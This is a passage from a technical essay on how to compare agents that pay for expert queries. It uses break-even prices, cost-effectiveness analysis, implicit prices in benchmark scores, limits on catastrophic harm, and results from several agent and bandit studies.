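C cures more patients than any other agent at a budget of 20, but it isn't first at any price. The *upper concave hull* shows why. It is the lowest concave curve on or above every point in the plot of return against queries, shaped like a string pulled tight over the top of the points.

For the four agents together, the string touches A's points at 0 and 10 evaluations and B's at 50 and 100. It runs straight from A's 60 cures at 10 evaluations to B's 80 at 50, passing through 65 cures at 20 evaluations. C cures 64 at 20 evaluations, so its point lies just under the string.

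At price $c$, all points with the same net return lie on a line with slope $c$. As this line slides down from above, the first point it touches has the highest net return, and that point is always on the hull. The hull's straight pieces have slopes 2, 0.5 and 0.2, which are the prices at which the best choice changes. Below 0.2, the best choice is B with 100 evaluations; from 0.2 to 0.5, it is B with 50; from 0.5 to 2, it is A with 10; and above 2, it is A with none.

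C comes closest to leading at a price of 0.5, where A and B both net 55 cures and C nets 54. At lower prices B is further ahead of C, and at higher prices A is. If C cured 66 patients instead of 64 with 20 evaluations, it would lead at prices from 0.47 to 0.6.

A hospital with several groups of patients can cure more people by mixing A and B than by using C for every group, with the same number of evaluations. Suppose it has four groups of 100 patients. Using C with 20 evaluations for each group takes 80 evaluations and cures 256 patients. Using A with 10 evaluations for each of three groups and B with 50 for the fourth also takes 80 evaluations, and cures 260.

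A hospital with one group and a grant for exactly 20 evaluations can't mix agents like this, so it should still choose C. C also comes second at every price below 0.4, which matters if B is unavailable.

### Telling the agent the price

Agents that take the price into account when deciding whether to ask, as Krueger and colleagues' rule does, need a new run at each price. An ideal agent would do at least as well as its re-priced line, because it could always keep its old behaviour. It could also beat the best fixed budget by asking more on some tasks than on others. Ning and colleagues found that, at a price of 0.5 points per thousand tokens, a rule that decided whether to search on each question could gain 2.49 points over the better of always searching and never searching. That rule got its information about each question for free, so a working agent might gain less.

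Real agents can fall below the line. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARIA, a controller that decides when a cheap language model should consult a more expensive one. ARIA learns from a reward of 1 for each solved task minus a fixed charge for each consultation. The paper tests it at three charges on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. The net returns below are calculated from the published success rates and numbers of consultations, with everything in percentage points.

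| Charge per consultation | Consultations per task | Tasks solved | Net return | Net return of the low-charge policy at this charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 2.78 | 48.0% | 39.8 | 39.8 |
| 10.3 | 2.03 | 34.0% | 13.1 | 19.3 |
| 14.7 | 1.55 | 29.3% | 6.5 | 7.0 |

At the middle charge, the policy made for that charge nets 13.1 points, but the policy made for the lowest charge would have netted 19.3. The cheap model alone nets 18.0 at any charge, so ARIA would have done better at the two higher charges if it had never consulted.

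This isn't a fair test of how well ARIA can adapt. Sowietzki and colleagues recalculated the policies for the higher charges from training runs collected at the lowest one, without training new controllers, and they describe the results as a sensitivity check. The training tasks were also easier than the test tasks, since at least one of the two models had already solved each of them, and this may have made consultation look more useful than it was. Still, comparing each new policy with the old policy at the new price takes no extra work, and it shows whether an agent has made good use of the price.

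### The same calculation in health economics

Health economists compare treatments that differ in cost and effect with a standard measure, the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio. *Using and interpreting cost-effectiveness acceptability curves* (Fenwick, Marshall and colleagues, 2006) defines it as the difference in average cost divided by the difference in average effect. This is the reciprocal of the break-even price, with money in place of queries. A treatment is worth adopting if the ratio is below the most that the health service would pay for one unit of health.

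With more than two options, the analyst lists them in order of cost, removes any that cost more and do less than another, and calculates each ratio against the option before. For the best agent at each budget, with £5,000 per evaluation, this gives:

| Option | Cures | Cost per extra cure | After removing C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no evaluations | 40 | – | – |
| A, 10 evaluations | 60 | £2,500 | £2,500 |
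| C, 20 evaluations | 64 | £12,500 | – |
| B, 50 evaluations | 80 | £9,375 | £10,000 |
| B, 100 evaluations | 90 | £25,000 | £25,000 |

C's extra cures cost £12,500 each, but the next step up, to B, costs only £9,375 per cure. Anyone willing to pay for the step to C would therefore be willing to go on to B. Health economists call this extended dominance. *Cost-Utility Analysis of Venous Thromboembolism Prophylaxis Strategies*, a study of preventing blood clots after joint surgery, defines it as when a combination of two other options would cost less and do more. O'Day, Meissner and Bramley's *Ruling Out Extendly Dominated Options Using an ICER Matrix* says that analysts must exclude such options before drawing the efficiency frontier, health economists' name for the hull. Dividing £5,000 by the three ratios left in the last column gives the slopes of the hull, which are 2, 0.5 and 0.2.

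The cost axis can use units other than money. *Public health impact of catch-up vaccination or additional booster doses*, a study of malaria vaccination, uses the number of extra doses per person, which is very close to counting queries. Its plots still show strategies that a combination of two others would beat, but leave them off the frontier. This is a sensible way to show an agent like C, because some readers will have a fixed budget.

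Incremental ratios are awkward for ranking the agents below the winner, because C has no ratio once it is removed, although its net return is still easy to calculate. Paulden (2020), in *Calculating and Interpreting ICERs and Net Benefit*, considers the ratios unnecessary, partly for this reason, and compares them with net benefit (the counterpart of net return) for finding the best option, ranking the rest and measuring the gaps between them. For agents, it makes sense to rank by net return and use break-even prices to show where the ranking changes.

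### How certain the leader is

With real data, a break-even price is only an estimate. With 20 separate runs per mean, as before, the difference between two means has a standard error of 1.9 cures. Dividing this error by the 40 evaluations that separate A and B gives a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.59 for their break-even price. A and C are only 10 evaluations apart (holding their budgets at 10 and 20), so the same error gives an interval of 0.03 to 0.77, which would hardly narrow down the price at which A overtakes C.

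Ratios like this become unstable when the denominator is close to zero. In medicine the denominator is the difference in health, which is often small and uncertain. The difference in queries is known exactly if the agents use all of a fixed budget, but it is uncertain if they choose when to stop.

*Acceptability curves* show the probability that each option has the highest net benefit at each price, without using the ratio. For agents, the experimenter can compute them from the same bootstrap as the interval for a crossing budget. In each resample, the experimenter calculates every agent's net return at each price and records which agent has the highest. The height of an agent's curve at a given price is the share of resamples in which it leads.

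Fenwick and colleagues' example compares two ways of treating an irregular heartbeat in 4,060 patients. Controlling the heart rate cost $5,077 less per patient than controlling the rhythm, and it was cheaper in all 10,000 resamples. Patients given rate control also lived 0.08 years longer on average. Although that difference wasn't statistically significant, the probability that rate control was the better choice was 99.94% for someone willing to pay $50,000 for a year of life, and never fell below 98.3% however much a year of life was worth.

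For the medical agents, the same assumptions about noise give these chances of being the true leader, with each agent at its best budget:

| Price | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 13% | 80% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 85% | 1% | 14% |

C never has the highest estimated mean, but at a price of 0.5 it still has about one chance in six of being the best agent. Only one or two more cures would put it on the hull, and 20 runs are too few to rule that out.

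The agent most likely to lead isn't always the best choice. Imagine an agent that is ahead of its rival by 1 cure in 60% of resamples and behind by 4 cures in the other 40%. Its average net return is 1 cure lower than the rival's, so a user who cares about average results should choose the rival. *Methods for Communicating the Impact of Parameter Uncertainty* (Wolff, Qendri and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends also plotting the *expected loss*, which is how far an agent falls short of the best one in each resample, averaged over all resamples. At a price of 0.5, this is about 0.9 cures for A and B and 1.9 for C. The difference between two agents' expected losses equals the difference between their mean net returns, so the loss curves cross exactly at the break-even prices.

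Expected losses are especially useful when there are many agents. In one of Wolff and colleagues' examples, with 37 options for breast cancer screening, one strategy had the highest mean net benefit in its price range but less than a 20% chance of being best. In another example, with 108 options, the acceptability curves were too low and crowded to read. Many options were nearly equal, so each had only a small chance of being best, but choosing the wrong one would have sacrificed little net benefit. A study that compares dozens of versions of the same agent would have this problem too.

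A common compromise is to plot the probability only for the option with the highest mean net benefit at each price. *Evaluating the impact and cost-effectiveness of typhoid conjugate vaccine schedules* does this for values of up to $2,500 per year of healthy life. The plot shows where the leader changes and how secure its lead is, but it doesn't show which agent is the main rival.

### Prices hidden inside a score

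Fenwick and colleagues observe that someone who makes a decision without stating a threshold still implies one. Similarly, any single score that combines an agent's return with the queries or dollars it uses implies a price. That price is the extra return needed to keep the score unchanged when the agent uses one more query (or one more dollar).

Sowietzki and colleagues' main score is called excess recovery. It takes the share of the performance gap between the cheap model and the expensive one that a method recovers, and subtracts the share of the cost gap that it uses up. On SWE-bench Verified, the cheap model solved 18.0% of the tasks for $11.48 and the expensive one solved 62.0% for $45.90. For a method that solves $S$ per cent of the tasks at a cost of $C$ dollars, the score is

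$$\text{ER}=\frac{S-18.0}{44.0}-\frac{C-11.48}{34.42}.$$

Multiplying excess recovery by 44.0 gives $S-1.28\,C$ plus a constant, where $S$ is the percentage of tasks solved and $C$ is the cost in dollars. Ranking methods by excess recovery is therefore the same as ranking them by net return at a price of 1.28 points per dollar. ARIA had the highest excess recovery, 0.37, and solved 48.0% of the tasks for $22.09.

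The hidden price depends on the two models' results, so it changes from one benchmark to the next. Because each run covers 40 or 50 tasks, the price also implies a value for each solved task.

| Benchmark | Gap in success | Gap in cost | Points per dollar | Implied value of a solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 44.0 points | $34.42 | 1.28 | $1.56 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 30.0 points | $51.23 | 0.59 | $3.42 |
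| τ²-bench (customer service) | 25.8 points | $17.43 | 1.48 | $1.69 |

Nobody chose these values. If the expensive model's supplier doubled its fees, every solved task would count for more in the score, even though the tasks hadn't changed.

Randomly assigning some tasks to the cheap model and the rest to the expensive one gives an excess recovery of zero, whatever the proportions. A positive score therefore shows that a method does better than random mixing at the same cost. But the size of the score ranks methods correctly only for users whose price matches the one built into the score.

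The published results show how much this matters. On SWE-bench Verified, these are the methods with the highest net return for different values of a solved task:

| Value of a solved task | Best method | Tasks solved | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $0.93 | Consult once, at the start | 24.0% | $10.90 |
| $0.93 to $1.71 | ARIA | 48.0% | $22.09 |
| $1.71 to $4.96 | Consult at every opportunity, up to ten times | 54.7% | $27.81 |
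| Above $4.96 | Expensive model alone | 62.0% | $45.90 |

ARIA is the best choice only if fixing one of these software problems is worth between about $0.93 and $1.71. The value implicit in the score, $1.56, falls inside that narrow range. The charge used in ARIA's training implies a similar value, about $1.66, so the score evaluates ARIA at nearly the value used in training. Someone who would pay $10 for a fix should use the expensive model alone. The boundaries are rough because each method had only three runs, and the expensive model's success rate had a standard deviation of 7.2 points between runs, about as large as its lead over consulting at every opportunity. Even so, these results give no reason to prefer ARIA when a fix is worth a lot. Sowietzki and colleagues published the success rates and costs, so readers can do this calculation themselves.

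The price hidden in Ask-F1 is harder to see. This score comes from a benchmark in which Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH*, removed or obscured three to five necessary pieces of information in each of 300 software and database tasks. They call each gap a blocker. Models can ask a simulated person for help, but get an answer only if the question is about a blocker. Ask-F1 combines precision, the share of questions that are relevant, with recall, the share of blockers that the model resolves:

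$$\text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

Suppose a model asks $n$ questions about $k$ blockers, and $r$ of the questions each resolve a different blocker. Precision is then $r/n$, recall is $r/k$, and their harmonic mean is $2r/(n+k)$. A model that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five blockers gets $8/55$, or 14.5%, so asking about everything scores poorly.

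One more question raises Ask-F1 only if its chance of resolving a new blocker is greater than $r/(n+k)$, which is half the agent's current score. This threshold is the implicit price of a question, measured in blockers. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.5% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 22.3%, so an extra question has an implicit price of 0.29 blockers for Claude and only 0.11 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Hand found the same fault in the area under the ROC curve, which also uses different units for different competitors.

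Trinh and colleagues also trained a model to ask better questions, using a reward that implies a different price. The model gains 0.3 for each relevant question, loses 0.1 for each irrelevant one, and receives a final reward equal to the share of blockers it found. With four blockers, a question is worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new one, however good the model is.

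Ask-F1 doesn't include whether the model completed the task. Trinh and colleagues intended it as a measure of how well a model asks, and they report pass rates separately. The two can give very different rankings, as on the software tasks:

| Model | Tasks passed | Questions per task | Ask-F1 | Net return at 1 point per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.4% | 4.7 | 29.9% | 4.7 |
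| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 2.7 | 41.1% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.0% | 1.5 | 33.2% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 1.8 | 35.6% | −0.5 |

Claude has the lowest Ask-F1 but passes the most tasks, where a task counts as passed if any of three attempts succeeds. It has the highest net return at every price below 2 points per question, and above that price all four models have a negative net return. If the question counts are per attempt, these prices should be a third as high, but the order is the same. On the database tasks, Ask-F1 ranks the models in the same order as net return at any price below about 3.7 points per question. At that price, GPT-5.4 overtakes Gemini in net return.

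Ratios also imply a price. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) scores language models by the expected cost of producing one correct solution. On the SWE-bench results above, consulting once at the start costs about $0.91 per solved task and ARIA costs $0.92, so the ratio treats them as nearly equal even though ARIA solves twice as many tasks. To keep the same ratio when its costs rise by a dollar, a method needs as many extra successes as it already gets per dollar, so the implied price of a dollar, measured in successes, is highest for the most efficient methods. Cost per correct solution is a good measure when a user can keep trying until an attempt succeeds and can recognise success for free. It suits the medical trial badly because the hospital can't start again with the same patients.

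## Choosing a range of prices, and when not to use a price

A and B have the same net return at a price of 0.5 cures per evaluation. That figure depends on the unit of return. If the hospital counts years of life instead, and each cure adds ten years, A and B tie at 5 years per evaluation. Both prices equal £5,000 per evaluation for a hospital that would pay £10,000 for a cure, and therefore £1,000 for a year of life.

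### Units

Suppose we multiply every return by a positive number $k$ and then add a constant $m$. The break-even price becomes

$$\frac{(kG_1+m)-(kG_2+m)}{q_1-q_2}=k\,c^*,$$

where $c^*$ is the old one. Multiplying all rewards by $k$ multiplies every break-even price by $k$, and the constant cancels. If 20 of the 100 patients would have recovered without treatment, subtracting them from every agent's score changes no ranking by net return. (It does change ratios such as cures per query.)

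The constant has to be the same for every run. Adding 1 to the reward at each step doesn't meet this condition if some agents finish sooner, because an agent that takes 200 steps gains 100 more than one that takes 100.

A nonlinear change of scale can change how agents rank, even when queries are free. Suppose the hospital scores a trial 1 if it cures at least 60 patients and 0 otherwise. A with 10 evaluations and B with 50 both score 1, so B's 20 extra cures add nothing to its score and A ranks higher at every positive price. With free queries, an agent that cures 100 patients in half of its runs and 30 in the rest cures more on average than one that always cures 60, but its average score is lower because it reaches the threshold only half the time.

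Differences in reward scale can distort a study's averages over several environments. Suppose asking 20 times raises the return from 5 to 9 in one game and from 500 to 900 in another. The gain is 80% in both, but the break-even price per query is 0.2 in the first and 20 in the second. At a price of 1, asking loses 16 points in the first game and gains 380 in the second, so an average of the two would mostly reflect the second. Unless the rewards share a real unit, such as pounds, the study needs to normalise both returns and prices within each environment before averaging them.

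### YRC-Bench

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) normalises the price by the expert's own reward. Its benchmark, whose journal version is *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), tests when an agent should hand over control. A novice agent that has mastered a set of training tasks faces harder or unfamiliar ones, such as finding a key and opening a door in an 8 × 8 grid after training on 5 × 5 grids. At each step, a coordination policy decides whether the novice or an expert acts. The expert is a simulated agent that is good at the new tasks, and the policy can't practise with it beforehand.

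The reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t=R(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\,\bar R\,x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the expert acts and 0 otherwise. (The published formula omits $x_t$, but the surrounding text implies it.) $\bar R$ is the expert's mean reward per step on the test tasks, which is its mean return divided by its mean episode length. If the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, $\bar R$ is 0.2, and at $\alpha=0.5$ each expert step costs 0.1. At $\alpha=1$, a policy that always hands over control nets about zero.

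Danesh and colleagues run each policy at six values of $\alpha$, from 1/6 to 1 in equal steps, for 1,600 episodes each. They then draw 256 returns at each price, average them, and calculate the area under the six averages. They repeat this 1,000 times and report the mean area and its standard deviation. Because each draw uses 256 episodes instead of 1,600, the standard deviation is roughly 2.5 times what the full data would give, but it leaves out variation between training runs.

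The study compared 23 methods in 19 environments (three grid worlds, eleven video games and five robot-arm tasks) and evaluated more than 2,600 policies. No method had the largest area in more than three environments, which is about what chance would produce. If the winner in each environment were drawn at random from the 23 methods, some method would win at least three times about three-quarters of the time.

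Handing control to the expert at random, with a fixed probability chosen in a simulated version of the test, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. The sophisticated methods mostly ask when the novice's confidence falls below a threshold or when the situation looks unfamiliar. In 10 of the 19 environments, policies trained directly on the test tasks with the expert present did substantially better than these methods.

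### What the six prices leave out

If the same coordination policy is used at all six prices in YRC-Bench, the area ranks policies exactly as net return at the single price $\alpha=7/12$ would. The policy's inputs include the state and the novice's internal signals but not the price, so its expected net return falls linearly as $\alpha$ rises, and the average of a straight line is its value at the midpoint. A user whose price is 0.1 would learn more from the policy's mean return and its mean number of expert steps.

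The grid also omits free queries and every price below 1/6, although an expert that is a program needing little compute could easily have a lower price. It has no price above 1 either, although choosing when to query matters most at high prices, and a well-timed query can be worth far more than the expert's average step. Suppose an expert earns 10 points over 100 steps, so $\bar R$ is 0.1. If one expert step at a locked door turns a complete failure into a success, that step is worth 10 points, and a query there is worthwhile at any $\alpha$ below 100.

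Dividing by the expert's mean reward also corrects for scaling but not for added constants. In the medical trial, an expert that cures 90 patients out of 100 has a mean reward of 0.9, so $\alpha=0.5$ sets the price at 0.45 cures per query. If the hospital instead scores a cure as 0 and a failure as −1, the expert's mean reward is −0.1. The price is then negative, and the agent would gain reward by asking. Dividing by the gap in mean reward between the expert and the unaided agent avoids this, because neither scaling the rewards nor adding a constant affects a price stated as a fraction of that gap. This works badly if the expert is hardly better than the agent.

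### Averaging over prices

For the medical agents, the user picks the best budget at each price, so the best net return follows a curve rather than a straight line as the price changes. An average over prices therefore depends on the whole range. The table gives this average, weighting all prices equally.

| Prices, in cures per evaluation | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 55.3 | 56.4 | 54.1 | 45.5 |
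| 0 to 2 | 50.1 | 41.0 | 44.5 | 36.5 |
| Six prices from 1/6 to 1 | 54.2 | 51.5 | 52.3 | 43.3 |

B has the highest average over prices from 0 to 1, but the third highest over prices from 0 to 2. A's average overtakes B's once the top of the range passes about 1.07. B also ranks third on a grid like YRC-Bench's, which leaves out the low prices where B is furthest ahead.

The ranking also depends on whether equal weight is given to every price or to every value of a cure. Prices from 0.1 to 1 correspond to hospitals that would pay from £50,000 down to £5,000 for a cure. A leads B by 54.6 to 53.2 when every price in that range has equal weight, but B leads A by 69.0 to 57.8 when every value of a cure does. Both calculations use the same hospitals and agents, but the first gives more than half of its weight to hospitals that would pay less than £10,000.

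A good range of prices comes from the people who will use the agents. If researchers know nothing about those people, they can start the range at zero and end it at the lowest price at which no agent gains by asking, which is 2 cures in this example. But this upper limit depends on which agents are compared. A list of break-even prices avoids the need to choose a range, because each reader can find the interval between them that contains their own price.

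### Estimating a price from people's time

Many annotators work for an hourly wage. If a query takes $h$ hours, the hourly wage is $w$ and one unit of reward is worth $v$, the query price is $hw/v$ in units of reward. We can measure $h$ by timing queries, but $v$ is a judgment.

Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, timed people on three kinds of query for teaching a program which words are positive and which are negative. A person could label one word, pick the most positive or most negative of four words and label it, or rank all four and mark where the positive ones end. They then used simulated annotators, built from human ratings, to count how many queries the program needed to reach 75% accuracy. The last column is the time per query multiplied by the number of queries.

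| Query | Seconds per query | Queries needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.37 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs by far the fewest queries, but picking takes the least total time. The difference in time is small, and ranking would be faster if people could rank four words in under 15.9 seconds.

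Guesses about the effort a query takes can be fairly inaccurate. Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, studied ways for people to tell a program which trade-off they want, for example between a high radiation dose to a tumour and a low dose to the bladder. They first assumed that comparing two options takes 1 unit of effort, adjusting a target or limit with a slider takes 2, and ranking takes 1 unit per option. Then they timed 21 people choosing magazine covers.

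| Feedback | Mean time and standard deviation, in seconds | Rounded cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two options | 2.8 ± 1.4 | 1 |
| Adjust a target or limit | 9.7 ± 4.7 | 3 |
| Rank all options | 11.5 ± 12.3 | 4 |
| Rank only some options | 16.7 ± 14.0 | 5 |

The researchers rounded the costs themselves, although 16.7 seconds is nearer to 6 times the baseline than 5. Ranking only some of the options took longer than ranking all of them, perhaps because people first had to decide which ones to rank, but the times varied so widely that this order is doubtful. Re-running the simulations with the measured costs is the right check when a price is uncertain. Chen and colleagues did this, and their own method, which uses the sliders, still came first.

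Answering a query takes mental effort as well as time. On a five-point scale of mental effort, participants gave the slider method 3.75 and full ranking 2.25, although full ranking took slightly longer on average. A price based on time would therefore be higher for full ranking, even though a tired annotator might well prefer it.

### Prices that change during a run

A fixed price per query assumes that the hundredth answer costs as much and helps as much as the first. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) uses published figures showing that radiologists reading mammograms caught 78% of cancers at first but 66% after 100 continuous readings. At the same fee per reading, the cost of each cancer found rises by 18%. 100 queries in one sitting are therefore worth less than 100 spread over ten sittings, and researchers comparing agents should report how they spaced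 the queries. Danesh and colleagues list fixed query costs among the limitations of their benchmark.

Delay is harder to price because the return may already reflect some of the harm it does. If patients get worse while an agent waits for an answer, the number of cures already reflects that harm, and adding it to the price would count it twice. The price should cover only what the return leaves out, such as the cost of an idle operating theatre.

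When answers differ in quality, a single count of queries is not enough. If a junior doctor charges £500 for an evaluation and a senior doctor charges £5,000, the net return is $G-c_1q_1-c_2q_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two doctors' prices and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the numbers of queries to each. The junior doctor's mistakes need no extra charge, because they already lower the agent's true-reward return.

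### Harm that nobody can undo

At a price of 0.5 cures per evaluation, saving 20 evaluations makes up for losing 10 cures. A hospital might accept this trade if the ten uncured patients can try another treatment next month. If they die, many people would say that no number of saved evaluations makes up for their deaths, and that a fixed exchange rate is the wrong way to compare the agents.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call errors of this kind catastrophes. For example, a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. They treat an agent's shortfall in reward and its number of queries as separate objectives, and require it to do well on both. They note that the two could be combined but that it is unclear how to choose the trade-off, which is a weaker claim than saying that no exchange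 rate exists.

Irreversible harm also changes which oracles are useful. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether language-model agents know when not to act, points out that agents' critical actions are often irreversible, so recognising the problem late can't repair the damage. An oracle that recommends an action beforehand can prevent the first catastrophe, which an oracle that reports the true reward after each action can't do.

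Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give the agent an oracle of this second kind, which they call a mentor. They also replace the usual sum of rewards with a product. If $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened yet, the agent's score over $T$ steps is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t.$$

An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step looks excellent on average, but its chance of getting through 1,000 steps is only 37%. Standard learning guarantees ensure only that the average loss per step goes to zero, so the total loss can still grow without limit. Plaut, Zhu and Russell instead want the agent's total chance of catastrophe to approach the mentor's.

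They prove that, without further assumptions, this takes constant supervision. If the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of steps, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a perfectly safe mentor. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so a query in one section gives no information about the others. With 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 queries, at least 9,000 sections never get a query, and the agent has to guess in those. In their construction, each wrong guess has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is less than 1 in 70,000.

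The positive result needs two assumptions. Advice about one situation must be nearly as safe in similar situations, and the mentor's policy must belong to a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes are harmless. The agent keeps a running guess at the mentor's policy and acts on it only if the mentor has recommended the same action in a similar enough situation. Otherwise it asks the mentor. As the number of steps grows, both the rate of asking and the extra risk of catastrophe go to zero. The 2025 paper extends this result to agents that must also earn a high reward.

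The guarantee can require many queries. In the 2025 paper, the bound on queries over $T$ steps grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 queries with one feature and about 530,000 with ten. These are worst-case figures. An agent may need far fewer queries in practice, but an experiment would have to show that.

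*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can't ask a mentor for help but can decline to act when a situation looks unfamiliar. Such an agent uses no queries and may cause no harm, but it may also achieve very little. Comparing agents only on queries and harm would rank it first, so the results should also include return.

### A limit on harm instead of a price

Instead of setting a price, we can set a limit on harm and find the fewest queries each agent needs to stay within it. Suppose the medical trial also records permanent injuries from treatment, with these invented averages per 100 patients.

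| Agent | Budget 0 | Budget 10 | Budget 20 | Budget 50 | Budget 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

With a limit of one injury, C needs 20 evaluations to qualify, B needs 50, and A and D never qualify, so C is the best choice by this rule. The hospital can also put a price on evaluations and choose the setting with the highest net return among those that meet the injury limit. B then ranks first when the price is below 0.533 cures per evaluation, and C ranks first when it is higher.

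Harm is worth plotting separately, with its spread as well as its average. *SHAPO* (2026), on safer exploration in reinforcement learning, plots return against the rate of harm for two simulated tasks and against total failures for two others. Both the standard methods and the paper's new one reduced average harm, but only the new one consistently reduced harm in the worst episodes.

Measuring the risk of a rare catastrophe takes many runs. If an agent has no catastrophes in 20 runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability of catastrophe per run is still 14%. Bringing that limit below 1% takes about 300 runs without a catastrophe. A study with the usual number of seeds can compare agents on frequent, minor harms, but it can't show that any of them is safe enough for surgery.

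### Does a limit imply a price?

Defenders of prices reply that a limit implies a price. A limit of one injury selects C with 20 evaluations. Adding up evaluations and injuries at a fixed rate leads to the same choice if an injury counts as between 6.7 and 150 evaluations, or about £33,000 to £750,000. Lowering the limit to half an injury selects B with 100 evaluations, which a fixed rate would select only if preventing an injury is worth more than about £830,000.

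Constrained optimisation makes this precise. Let $J_R$ be an agent's expected return, $J_C$ its expected harm and $d$ the limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the limit with a price $\lambda$ on harm, and the agent maximises

$$J_R-\lambda\,(J_C-d).$$

During training, the price rises when harm exceeds the limit and falls when harm is below it, but never drops below zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the final price a shadow price, meaning the rate at which the best achievable result would improve if the limit were loosened slightly. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that if some policy stays strictly within the limits, the problem with limits and the problem with the right prices have the same optimal value.

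The reply is right that a limit doesn't avoid the trade-off. Anyone who sets a limit above zero accepts some harm in exchange for fewer queries or a higher return, and it is worth calculating the implied price to check whether it is absurd. But limits and prices are less closely equivalent when there are only a few agents to choose from. The proof requires the best return to be a concave function of the limits, and with a handful of agents it needn't be. For example, C is the best of the four agents for cures under a limit of 20 evaluations, although it isn't the best at any price.

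More importantly, *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) interprets the implied price as a measure of how hard the limit is to satisfy, and notes that it changes with the limit, so it isn't a fixed valuation of harm. Two hospitals with the same limit can have very different implied prices because one has more difficult patients. Setting a limit fixes the amount of harm, whereas setting a price lets it vary, and a user who guesses the price wrongly may not find out until the harm has happened.

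*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how large that error can be. Its method searches for the right price on harm, up to a maximum set by the experimenter. With a maximum of 2, harm in a simulated drone task was more than 13 times the limit. With a maximum of 5, it was about a quarter of the limit, and with 10 it was zero. Raising the maximum also reduced the reward on some tasks that were already safe.

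Choosing the maximum price by its effect on return would not reliably prevent this. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the top of its range at the highest tested price on harm that keeps return above 75% of its level with no price. In one driving task, even the lowest tested price, 0.3, didn't meet this requirement, and the researchers used it anyway. The rule limits how much return the agent gives up, but it doesn't check whether the remaining harm is acceptable. If a study does put a price on irreversible harm, it should report the harm that results at each price, so that readers can see which prices meet their limit.

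## What happened to rankings when studies changed the price

Most comparisons of query-using agents set a single price. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest test of a changing price. It has eight methods predict the temperature in Jena, Germany, every four hours, and re-tunes each method at each of six prices.

### Eight methods at six fees

In each round, a simple model makes a prediction. The agent can use it for free or pay a fee to see a prediction from one of four experts, which are trained models that take turns from a pool of twelve. The agent has to decide before it sees the answer. At the end of the round it learns the actual temperature whether or not it paid, so the agent pays only for advice and sees the true reward for free. The score is the squared error of the final prediction plus any fee, so lower is better.

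The lowest fee was about 0.17 squared degrees, and the highest was 50 times that. At each fee, the researchers chose every method's settings by their cost on one stretch of data and then measured the cost on another. The search for settings was equally large for every method.

The paper's own method, Response-Aware UCB, learns to correct the answers it buys. If an expert always forecasts two degrees too high, the method learns to subtract two degrees. The seven methods it is compared with use the answers uncorrected. Most of these methods are optimistic, and optimism does lead to queries here, because buying an answer is itself an action with an uncertain payoff.

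The table gives the mean cost at each fee, with the percentage of rounds in which the method asked in brackets.

| Method | Fee 0.17 | Fee 0.51 | Fee 0.85 | Fee 1.28 | Fee 2.13 | Fee 8.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response-Aware UCB | 3.711 (96) | 3.984 (79) | 4.024 (9.7) | 4.079 (8.2) | 4.117 (1.9) | 4.174 (0.1) |
| SharedLinUCB | 4.022 (22) | 4.201 (14) | 4.180 (6.1) | 4.242 (5.1) | 4.202 (0.7) | 4.182 (0) |
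| SleepingLinUCB | 4.030 (36) | 4.277 (34) | 4.240 (18) | 4.444 (24) | 4.417 (12) | 4.190 (0.1) |
| D-LinUCB | 4.078 (49) | 4.371 (33) | 4.447 (29) | 4.452 (27) | 4.485 (17) | 4.552 (2.7) |
| LinTS | 4.119 (22) | 4.167 (13) | 4.177 (7.1) | 4.233 (6.5) | 4.250 (2.1) | 4.182 (0) |
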